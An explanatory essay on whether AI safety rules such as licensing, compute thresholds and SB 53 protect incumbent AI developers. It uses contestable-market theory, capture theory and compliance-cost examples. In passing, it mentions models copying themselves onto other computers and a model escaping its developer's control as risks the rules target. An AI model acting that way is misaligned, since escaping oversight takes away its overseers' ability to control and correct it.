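# Does AI safety regulation protect incumbents? Contestability and the regulatory moat argument

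## What a contestable market is and which AI rules are in dispute

AI safety regulation refers to laws and proposals that require companies training highly capable AI models to test them, disclose how they manage the risks or, in the strictest versions, get permission before training or releasing them. Critics argue that such rules create a regulatory moat, an advantage for incumbents that arises because compliance costs newcomers relatively more. Defenders reply that lawmakers can limit the requirements to frontier developers, the few companies whose models are among the most capable at the time.

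How much harm a regulatory moat does depends on what kept incumbents in check before the rule took effect. In the early 1980s, a group of economists argued that the threat of new firms entering a market can keep even a sole seller in check, whereas the usual view credits the number of existing rivals.

### Hit-and-run entry

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defined a contestable market as one that a newcomer can enter on equal terms, with the same technology and no handicap in how buyers see its product, and can leave while recovering what it spent to enter. Suppose a lone seller charges $12 for something that costs $10 to supply. A newcomer can copy the operation, charge $11.50, take the customers and, once the incumbent cuts its price, sell the equipment and leave. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. To prevent it, the incumbent has to cut its price to cost in advance, so it earns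 only a normal return even though nobody has entered. It also has to be efficient, because a newcomer could undercut a wasteful incumbent in the same way.

Baumol argued that when entry costs are negligible, high concentration and a long record without entry "may be signs of virtue, not of vice". The same reasoning creates a "heavy presumption" against any regulatory barrier to entry. That presumption rests on an analysis of prices and production costs that leaves out harm to third parties, which safety rules are meant to prevent, so a good enough safety case could outweigh the presumption.

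The logic fits in one line. Let π be the profit a newcomer makes each month while incumbents leave their prices alone, T the number of months before they respond, and S the sunk cost, meaning the money spent on entry that the newcomer cannot recover on leaving. If profit disappears once the incumbents respond, entry pays when

π × T > S

A newcomer that can make $2 million a month for six months will enter if its sunk cost is below $12 million. In Baumol's limiting case, the sunk cost is zero, so even a very short period of profit is enough for it to enter.

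A safety rule can affect either side of this inequality. Compliance spending that a firm cannot recover raises S. A waiting period can shorten T, because incumbents may see the newcomer coming and prepare their response. If a public review takes four of the six months, the newcomer in the example has two months of profit left, or $4 million. A project with a sunk cost of $5 million would then lose money, even if the review itself cost nothing.

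### Why few real markets fit

Baumol conceded that real markets are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable" and offered the idea as a benchmark. The standard objection is that incumbents respond fast, nearly every business has some sunk costs, and the theory fails when both are true. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, gave the sharpest version. An entrant must sink a small sum ε before it can compete. Once it has, the two firms cut prices until price equals marginal cost, and neither earns anything. The entrant expects to lose ε and stays out, so the incumbent goes on charging the full monopoly price, however small ε is. This argument sets T to zero in the entry condition, so no profit margin will attract a rival. Stiglitz added that spending on research and development is mostly sunk, so the theory fits innovative industries especially badly.

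This result depends on a price war after entry. If the firms compete less fiercely, an entrant keeps some profit, so a small sunk cost deters it less. Stefanadis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued that entrants may also recover their sunk costs if they can sign up customers before committing money. On this view, whether sunk costs deter entry depends mainly on how hard such contracts are to arrange.

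Evidence from laboratory markets weighs against the strong form of the theory. Coursey, Isaac and colleagues (1984), in *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs*, ran experimental markets in which sunk costs were neither zero nor prohibitive. They found weaker support for the theory and a wide variety of outcomes. Shepherd (1995), in *Contestability vs. Competition*, judged the theory's assumptions extremely strict and the theory fragile when they fail. It seems safest to treat contestability as a matter of degree and to ask how far any rule moves S and T. The question matters for AI because training a leading model costs a great deal and running it costs little. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that this cost structure pushes the market towards a few producers.

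### Fixed costs, sunk costs and two meanings of "barrier"

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces, but it need not be sunk, meaning that the firm cannot recover it. Lundy (1986), in *Evaluating the Operational Content of Contestable Market Theory*, reports two examples from the 1982 book by Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig. An airline needs at least one aircraft to fly a route, however few passengers it carries, but it can move that aircraft to another route, so the cost is fixed but not sunk. A carmaker cannot recover the cost of assembly machinery during the machinery's life, so that cost is sunk, but it is not permanently fixed because in a shrinking market the firm could eventually return to building cars by hand. Lundy counts licence fees, research and technical training as sunk to the degree that they are specific to one product.

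Compliance costs, too, are only partly sunk. A safety team's salaries are largely a fixed cost that ends when the company leaves the market. The cost of an outside evaluation of one model is sunk, because no other company can buy the results and use them for its own model. When critics quote a total cost of compliance, only the sunk part affects hit-and-run entry.

Economists also disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) sets out the two main definitions. Joe Bain defined a barrier as anything that lets established firms hold prices above cost without attracting new competitors. George Stigler defined it as a cost that entrants must bear but incumbents do not. A testing requirement that imposes the same costs on every firm can therefore be a barrier under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's.

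Schmalensee's model shows how. Demand is Q = 1 − P, running costs are zero, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each entrant must sink a sum F. If one incumbent is already there, N entrants can all make a profit only when

F < 1/(N + 2)²

The limit is about 0.111 for one entrant, 0.0625 for two and 0.04 for three. If F is 0.05, two firms enter, which makes three sellers and a price of 0.25. A testing duty that costs every firm 0.02, including the incumbent, raises F to 0.07, so only one firm enters and the price rises to 0.33. The incumbent's profit rises from 0.0625 to about 0.091 after deducting the cost of testing, so an incumbent can gain from a rule that costs every firm the same amount.

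The incumbent can also lose. If F starts at 0.042, the same duty raises it to 0.062, two firms still enter, and the incumbent is 0.02 poorer. So an equal duty protects incumbents only when it deters a firm that would otherwise have entered. Losing an entrant does not always harm society as a whole. Schmalensee notes that in models of this kind, extra firms can duplicate sunk costs that exceed the benefit of the lower price.

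Stigler's definition instead requires unequal treatment. A law that exempted models already on the market and made newcomers test theirs would be a barrier in this sense too. Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, borrows an example from Stigler in which a government caps an industry at 100 firms and sells the licences on an open market. Every firm pays the market price for its licence, so there is no barrier under Stigler's definition, even though the law plainly restricts entry. Carlton prefers to ask how quickly entry reduces high profits, and warns that when demand is uncertain and costs are sunk, even a competitive industry can go for long periods with good profits and no entrants. American courts have not settled on one definition either. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (2005), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepts both definitions.

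Proponents of the moat argument need only Bain's sense of a barrier to entry. They have to show that a rule keeps some newcomers away, but not that it singles them out.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Incumbents that can gain from rules have a reason to ask for them. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry, whether by making rules stricter or weaker. Economists usually trace the idea to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase. Stigler held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that it operates mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry with political power will usually prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers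 who would share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Aircraft may be easy to move between routes, but a new airline still needs permission to fly.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railway hauls were longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Road safety does not easily explain the difference. Yet limits were also looser in states with better roads, as a legislature worried about road damage would choose, so both private interest and public purpose influenced the rules.

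Two qualifications in Stigler's article bear on AI. He accepted that some regulations are plainly onerous for the regulated industry. He also noted that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market, so when an industry captures its regulator, the largest firms are not always the ones in control. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

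Many later readers have found the "as a rule" too strong. An essay in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists this overclaim first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule may do good on balance and still burden small firms more than large ones. This view separates two claims that critics of AI rules often conflate. One is that a rule has the effect of creating a moat, which can happen even when everyone who wrote the rule meant well. The other is that the rule came about through capture.

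Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how sincere and self-interested supporters can back the same law. Baptists want bars and liquor stores closed on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers want them closed because they sell illegally on the day when legal sellers cannot. Yandle came to the idea in the 1970s while reviewing proposed regulations as a government economist, when he was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in eliminating costly ones. He argued that regulators have their own interests and like simple, uniform rules that are easy to enforce. The fixed cost of such rules also weighs most on small firms.

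The bootleggers' support for a law is a reason to examine its details, where self-interested supporters can most easily get something the sincere ones never asked for. The parable is easy to misuse by treating that support as evidence that the Baptists are wrong about drink.

### Four kinds of AI rule

Under licensing, or an approval regime, a company may not train or release a model until an authority permits it. *Certified Safe (2024)* describes a detailed version based on the US certification of aircraft types. A company would need authorisation to begin a very large training run. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and on experiments to check whether the model meets them. The company could release the model only if it passed.

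A compute threshold limits certain duties to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers can attach almost any duty to the threshold, including a licence requirement. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to keep revising them, including what they measure.

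Transparency duties require developers to publish information about their models, such as their safety practices and the tests they ran before release. Bommasani and colleagues recommend pairing these duties with whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, either by agreement among developers or by government rule. One example would be a required wait between model generations.

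| Rule | Adds fixed cost | Adds delay | Can forbid entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Yes, for tests, filings and security | Yes, before training and again before release | Yes |
| Duties above a compute threshold | Yes, for models above the line | Only if the duty comes before release | Only if the duty is a licence |
| Transparency duties | Yes, usually modest | Little | No |
| Pacing | Little, apart from checks on compliance | Yes, by design | Yes, while the limit lasts, if it covers newcomers |

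A well-funded entrant can pay a fixed cost, and may pass part of the cost of delay on to its customers. Stigler cites a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal review, including the cost of waiting. But a company that is refused permission cannot enter, however much profit it expects. The moat argument is therefore strongest against licensing, which lets a regulator refuse entry, and weakest against transparency duties.

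The effect of pacing on entry depends on which developers it limits. A cap on the most advanced models holds back the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. A freeze on all large training runs also stops the followers, while the leaders keep the models they already have.

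## The case that safety rules protect incumbents

The moat argument became common in AI politics in May 2023, after Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, a leading developer, asked the US Senate for licensing. He proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take licences away (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). A model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself onto other computers, before release, and independent auditors would check the results.

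When Altman proposed licensing at the hearing, he tried to answer in advance the objection that it would protect incumbents. He said the regulatory pressure "should be on us" and on Google, and that the rules should leave room for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He thought a compute threshold was the easiest way to draw the line, though he preferred one based on what a model can do. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who testified beside Altman and also favoured licensing, agreed with him and warned that lawmakers might do nothing for safety and "just keep out the little players", because only large companies could carry the burden.

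### The critics of licensing

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in startups, gave the argument its best-known form a few weeks later. In an essay for the firm, he applied Yandle's parable of bootleggers and Baptists to AI and argued that "the problem with the Bootleggers is that they win". His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, and those banks are now much larger. This is thin evidence, since Andreessen does not estimate how large the banks would have grown without the law. He objects to government protection, not to company size. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises his closing plan as one in which both big companies and startups build AI aggressively.

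Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, were similarly suspicious of Altman's testimony. They argued that a company with investors to satisfy can protect its margins by innovating constantly or by persuading the government to limit the number of competitors. In their view, the capital needed for computing already makes entry difficult, and regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible".

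In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would be hard to enforce because malicious developers can ignore it. Governments could watch data centres for large training runs, but the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Licensing would therefore delay malicious developers by a few years at most, during which a handful of companies would control the best models. Thousands of applications would then share the same model and the same security flaws.

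A rule can be both unenforceable and a barrier to entry if honest challengers obey it and dishonest ones evade it. The public would then get a more concentrated market without the added safety. But the claim about evasion is much weaker at the frontier, where training still takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. If the law demands such a guarantee, the developer has to keep the model private and sell access through a restricted service. People inside the company still have the full model, which they can study, modify and use to build the next one faster. A licensing board would add to this advantage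 by deciding who may compete. Howard would instead regulate high-risk uses and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

The argument depends on how much assurance the law demands. An open-weight developer can meet a duty to run specified tests and publish the results, but not a duty to prove that no user can ever do harm.

### From critics of licensing to the White House

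By 2025 the moat argument had reached the US government. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). He told his audience to ask whether safety rules requested by a large incumbent would benefit the public or the incumbent. According to The Daily Signal, he also promised to keep Big Tech and "little tech" on "a level playing field".

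In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He repeated the accusation in August 2026 and mocked the idea of a federal agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, quotes him predicting "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", which would hold back American companies while China accepted no such limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that the company favours rules that spare smaller competitors.

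An essay by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, explains why incumbents might want protection now. The lead in frontier AI has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Companies under such pressure have more to gain from a rule that removes rivals, and entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have no lobbyists. The same figures show that incumbents have so far not managed to keep rivals away.

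Some people who hold a version of this view want more government action. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) objects that a few private companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier, and proposes a well-funded research commons. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

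Internal documents or lobbying records could in principle support Sacks's charge, which is about motive. Howard's charge is about effect, so judging it requires looking at how a rule changes an entrant's costs and options.

### Compliance costs and delay

A fixed compliance cost is a smaller share of revenue for a company with more sales. Suppose a law required every frontier developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and filings. That would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual sales and 20 percent for one with $100 million. The $40 billion figure is realistic, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites.

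Comparing the duty with revenue exaggerates the gap, though, because investors fund most of a young developer's spending. If the smaller company spends $500 million a year, the duty adds 4 percent to its costs, which is unwelcome but would rarely keep it from operating.

Delay can cost far more than paperwork. If the same company waits 90 days for approval while its staff and computers stand idle, it loses 90/365 of $500 million, or about $123 million. An incumbent may face the same wait, but it can keep selling its previous model. The estimate is an upper bound on wasted spending, since a sensible company would use the time to improve its product or start on the next one. It leaves out sales lost if a rival launches first.

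Review periods can also grow. According to *Certified Safe*, the US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. In the example, a 180-day wait would cost up to $247 million. Congress acted after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, so the longer wait had a safety purpose that the calculation does not include.

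The entry condition shows when such costs change a newcomer's decision to enter. Suppose a newcomer can earn $300 million before the incumbents respond, and does not recover one year's compliance spending or the cost of the wait. The table shows the newcomer's gain or loss from entering.

| Sunk cost before the rule | No rule | $20 million duty | Duty and 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | +$200 million | +$180 million | +$57 million |
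| $200 million | +$100 million | +$80 million | −$43 million |
| $290 million | +$10 million | −$10 million | −$133 million |
| $2 billion | −$1.7 billion | −$1.72 billion | −$1.843 billion |

The duty alone blocks entry only when the sunk cost is between $280 million and $300 million, as it is for the entrant at $290 million. At $100 million entry is still profitable, and at $2 billion it was unprofitable even without the duty. Adding the wait lowers the bottom of the range to about $157 million, so critics have a stronger case against the wait than against the paperwork.

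The result also depends on how much a company expects to earn. A company prepared to sink $2 billion must expect to earn more than that, so a $20 million compliance cost is less than 1 percent of its expected earnings. Costs of this size would therefore matter most to developers well below the frontier, if the law applied to them.

### Incumbents' habits and open weights

Even a rule with a low total cost can favour incumbents if it requires what they already do. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed a former congressional staffer who suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Suppose a law requires a particular kind of safety report that three leading companies already publish. Those companies change nothing, while a newcomer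 with a different and perhaps better method has to start producing the report.

Incumbents are well placed to bring this about because they know more about the technology than legislators do. R Street's essay notes that they can use this knowledge to shape legal definitions, such as who counts as a developer. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) adds that early legislation can lock in early designs. It favors relying on general law, such as liability for harm, until a real gap appears. But rules that copy the leaders' practices also have an innocent explanation. Lawmakers who want a workable standard will look at what companies have already shown they can do. Writing a voluntary practice into law also stops the leaders from dropping it when it becomes inconvenient.

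Open-weight developers face a different problem, because they cannot control what people do with a model after releasing it. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, but a developer that publishes the weights has no such control over copies already downloaded.

Liability could widen this gap. Suppose misuse of a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm, and the law makes the developer pay for all of it. The expected cost is $50 million a year. A company that hosts its model and prevents nine in ten such incidents expects to pay $5 million. The open-weight developer expects to pay the full $50 million, and it may earn nothing from most of the people who use its model.

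If those numbers were right, the $45 million difference would reflect real expected harm, and a law that didn't account for it would subsidise the riskier way of releasing a model. Howard responds that open models also let many more experts find and counter threats. Liability rules make developers pay for the harm but don't reward them for this benefit, so they could discourage open releases that do more good than harm. The argument depends on how large the benefit is, and Howard's support for it is mainly an analogy with open-source software and cybersecurity.

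Some critics of licensing support milder rules. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, calls licensure and several other proposals potentially "unnecessary and even toxic" to competition but supports well-designed transparency rules and audits. Zhang is writing about harmful or false chatbot output, which rival sources of information can partly correct. Competition between chatbots offers much less protection against a model that helps someone make a weapon.

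### Evidence from other industries

Kahn responds to Sacks that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But that count leaves out restaurants that never opened, so studies that follow a market before and after a new rule are more informative. Two of the best known are about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

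*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites, for example to place advertisements or measure traffic. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

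The likely parallel in AI is a business choosing a model. If a new law makes the business nervous about legal risk, it may prefer a famous supplier, even when a smaller one complies just as well. But the study measured how websites chose among suppliers and did not test whether a new supplier could enter. The overall effect also faded, which counts against treating a law's effect in its first weeks as permanent.

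*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) looks at entry directly, using data on 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the market, and half as many new apps entered in the quarters after GDPR took effect. The paper's model of the market implies that in the long run the law cut the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

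This is the strongest evidence that a well-meant rule can deter entry on a large scale. It applies poorly to frontier AI, because many app developers are individuals or tiny firms for whom a modest legal cost can exceed all expected profit. They resemble the entrant in the table with a sunk cost of $290 million, which was already close to giving up. The finding is a better guide to what would happen if safety duties applied to the thousands of small companies that adapt existing models or build products on them.

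*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) estimates the share of the wage bill spent on complying with government rules across the whole economy between 2002 and 2014. It combines records of the jobs at individual workplaces with information on the tasks in each occupation. The average share was 1.34 percent. The share rose with the number of employees up to about 500 and then declined, whereas the moat argument usually assumes that it simply falls with size.

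A plausible reason is that many rules exempt the smallest firms, while the largest can spread the cost over more workers. In AI, the concern is therefore less for the two-person startup than for the serious challenger with several hundred staff, which is large enough for the rules to apply but too small to comply cheaply. The estimates cover only wages, so they exclude delays and outside auditors' fees. They also cannot include companies that regulation prevented from starting.

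### When industry influence makes rules weaker

The arguments above concern rules strict enough to burden someone, but the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024 suggest that companies more often push against such rules. The interviewees worked in government, research and civil society, and the researchers approached nobody employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, though most also thought that industry had not yet captured US policy.

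Agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider, came up as an important channel for that influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, academic research in ten, companies' control over information in nine, and media influence and the status of industry figures in seven each. These counts record what informed people believed and do not measure how far any channel changed a law. One example of agenda-setting was the argument that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, which is also part of Sacks's case against an AI agency.

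In Europe, interviewees described industry efforts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two of them independently mentioned the French startup Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Companies challenging the incumbents also lobby, and an exemption can be a private favour just as a licence can.

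Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One was the former staffer who expected companies to seek laws that matched their own practices. Another, an economist, said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. The bottom row of the table supports this claim for compliance costs, but the claim doesn't hold for a licence that the government can refuse. The third said that developers were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds, because a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue has a position worth defending. The same experts might well answer differently today.

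Incumbents can gain from a strict rule that keeps rivals out or from a weak one that leaves their own conduct alone, and they may lobby for both in the same bill. Knowing that a company helped write a law is not enough to tell which it got. A critic who calls a strict rule a moat has to name the provision that a capable newcomer could not meet or afford, and show that the incumbents can.

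## The case that rules limited to the largest developers leave entry open

A rule cannot directly burden a newcomer it does not cover. Amodei based his defence on this point in August 2026, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker about whether regulation concentrates AI among a few companies and politicians. He called the choice between regulating AI and distributing it widely a false one. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and help their smaller competitors. California's SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic wants the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test frontier models more rigorously than less advanced ones.

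In the entry condition, a duty that falls only on the leaders leaves a newcomer's sunk cost S unchanged and may lengthen T, the time before incumbents respond. If mandatory tests delay the leader's next model by two months, a newcomer earning $2 million a month gains another $4 million to set against its sunk cost. Such regulation makes entry easier, but the advantage shrinks as the newcomer catches up, because it must take the same tests as the leaders once it reaches the frontier.

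Amodei also argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the law requires. Developers improve their models largely by training them with more computing power, so the advantage goes to whoever can afford the most chips. He thinks open-weight models help somewhat, but mainly shift power towards the companies with the most chips to run them. If he is right, repealing every safety rule would add few frontier developers. Rules could still do harm, since a company that can barely afford the computing power may be unable to afford a long wait for approval as well.

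### Who the laws cover

The leading laws and proposals combine a compute threshold with different tests of company size.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Company-size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million in revenue for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents |
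| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million in revenue for the full duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Independent testing, with government power to block a release |
| Leaked federal draft, October 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | $500 million in revenue for the upper tier | Outside evaluation every 180 days, safety plans, incident reports |

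Amodei's description of SB 53 slightly overstates the exemption. A developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP but earns less than $500 million must still publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents, though it does not have to publish a full safety framework. The law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to the larger developers.

New York's legislature first set its threshold at $100 million in computing costs, but amendments moved the law closer to California's. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). The approach lets developers design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and RAISE put duties only on model developers, whereas California's failed SB 1047 also covered computing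 providers and auditors.

The EU law is the hardest on a small company with a large model. It has no revenue exemption, although a developer can try to show that its model does not pose the systemic risks the law targets. Open-weight developers lose most of their usual exemptions above the threshold.

None of the three enacted laws in the table makes a company wait for a licence before release, so they avoid the delay that did the most damage in the earlier example. There seems to be no official or independent estimate of what the laws cost a frontier developer, so the calculations below keep the assumed $20 million a year. That is probably high for publishing documents and could be low for repeated outside testing.

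### Where the compute line falls

In October 2026 Sacks attacked the leaked draft in defense of startups. In his post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asks whether 10²⁵ FLOP is still the frontier and predicts that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

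If the leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, the 10²⁵ line is roughly a hundredth of that. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 6.9 million chip-hours on chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $14 million. With newer chips that perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rent for $4 an hour, it would cost about $11 million.

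| Training compute | Cost on the older chip | Cost on the newer chip | $20 million duty as a share of the older-chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | $11 million | 144% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million | $111 million | 14% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | $1.1 billion | 1.4% |

These figures cover one successful run and leave out salaries, data, experiments and failed attempts, so a developer's whole budget is several times larger. Even so, Sacks is right if only the cost of computing is counted. Many venture-backed companies can raise $14 million, and if the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost less than $5 million after three years. At this scale the assumed duty costs more than the training, while for a company at the frontier its cost is negligible.

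Fine-tuning could bring smaller companies under the rules much sooner. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft counts compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modification. On a broad reading, a startup that spends $50,000 adapting an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has trained a frontier model, though a narrow reading would count only the startup's own compute, which is far below the threshold. European Commission guidelines address this problem by treating a company that modifies someone else's model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A similar clause in the draft would answer much of Sacks's complaint.

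### A startup that grows past $500 million

The rest of his complaint depends on whether a company must meet both the compute test and the size test. The June framework requires both. Quartz (2026) describes it as covering models above 10²⁵ FLOP from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Under the leaked draft, by Rijo's account, anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, becomes a "frontier developer" whatever their revenue, but the main duties fall on the biggest developers.

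A startup with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for about $42 million, and spends well under $1 billion on research would be exempt under the June framework. It would also be exempt under SB 53 and RAISE, because its model is below 10²⁶ FLOP. The leaked draft would class it as a frontier developer in the lower tier. If it offers the model in Europe, the AI Act is the law most likely to burden it, because the Act's duties for the most capable models, in force since August 2025, apply in full.

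The startup has no obligations under the June framework until its revenue passes $500 million, when it must spend the full $20 million a year, or 4 percent of revenue, on compliance. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs another $40 million in sales to cover that cost. Between $500 million and $540 million, it would have been better off not growing, and some companies would delay a contract or accept a takeover offer from a larger developer that already has the compliance staff. At $600 million, the extra sales have brought in $50 million in profit, which more than covers the $20 million in new costs.

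A step like this slows companies near the line but stops very few. Lawmakers could soften it by phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $1 billion. Anthropic has raised its proposed cutoff. Its *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and invited startups to comment on where the cutoff should be.

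The spending test matters more for competition at the frontier. A challenger aiming for 10²⁷ FLOP would pay $1.4 billion for its final training run alone, so the June framework would cover it before it had sold anything. The exemption therefore protects companies behind the frontier, but not one that might displace OpenAI or Anthropic. That company is protected because complying would cost little compared with everything else it has to buy.

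### The complaint that the draft was too weak

Sacks warned that the draft would cover too many companies, while safety advocates complained that it would require too little of them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Both would require outside evaluation, but Anthropic's draft set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

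Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a dangerous model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk before it could stop the model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

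The draft would also override state laws on frontier safety, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Hashim notes that Anthropic's version went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Commerce could not set new standards either, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

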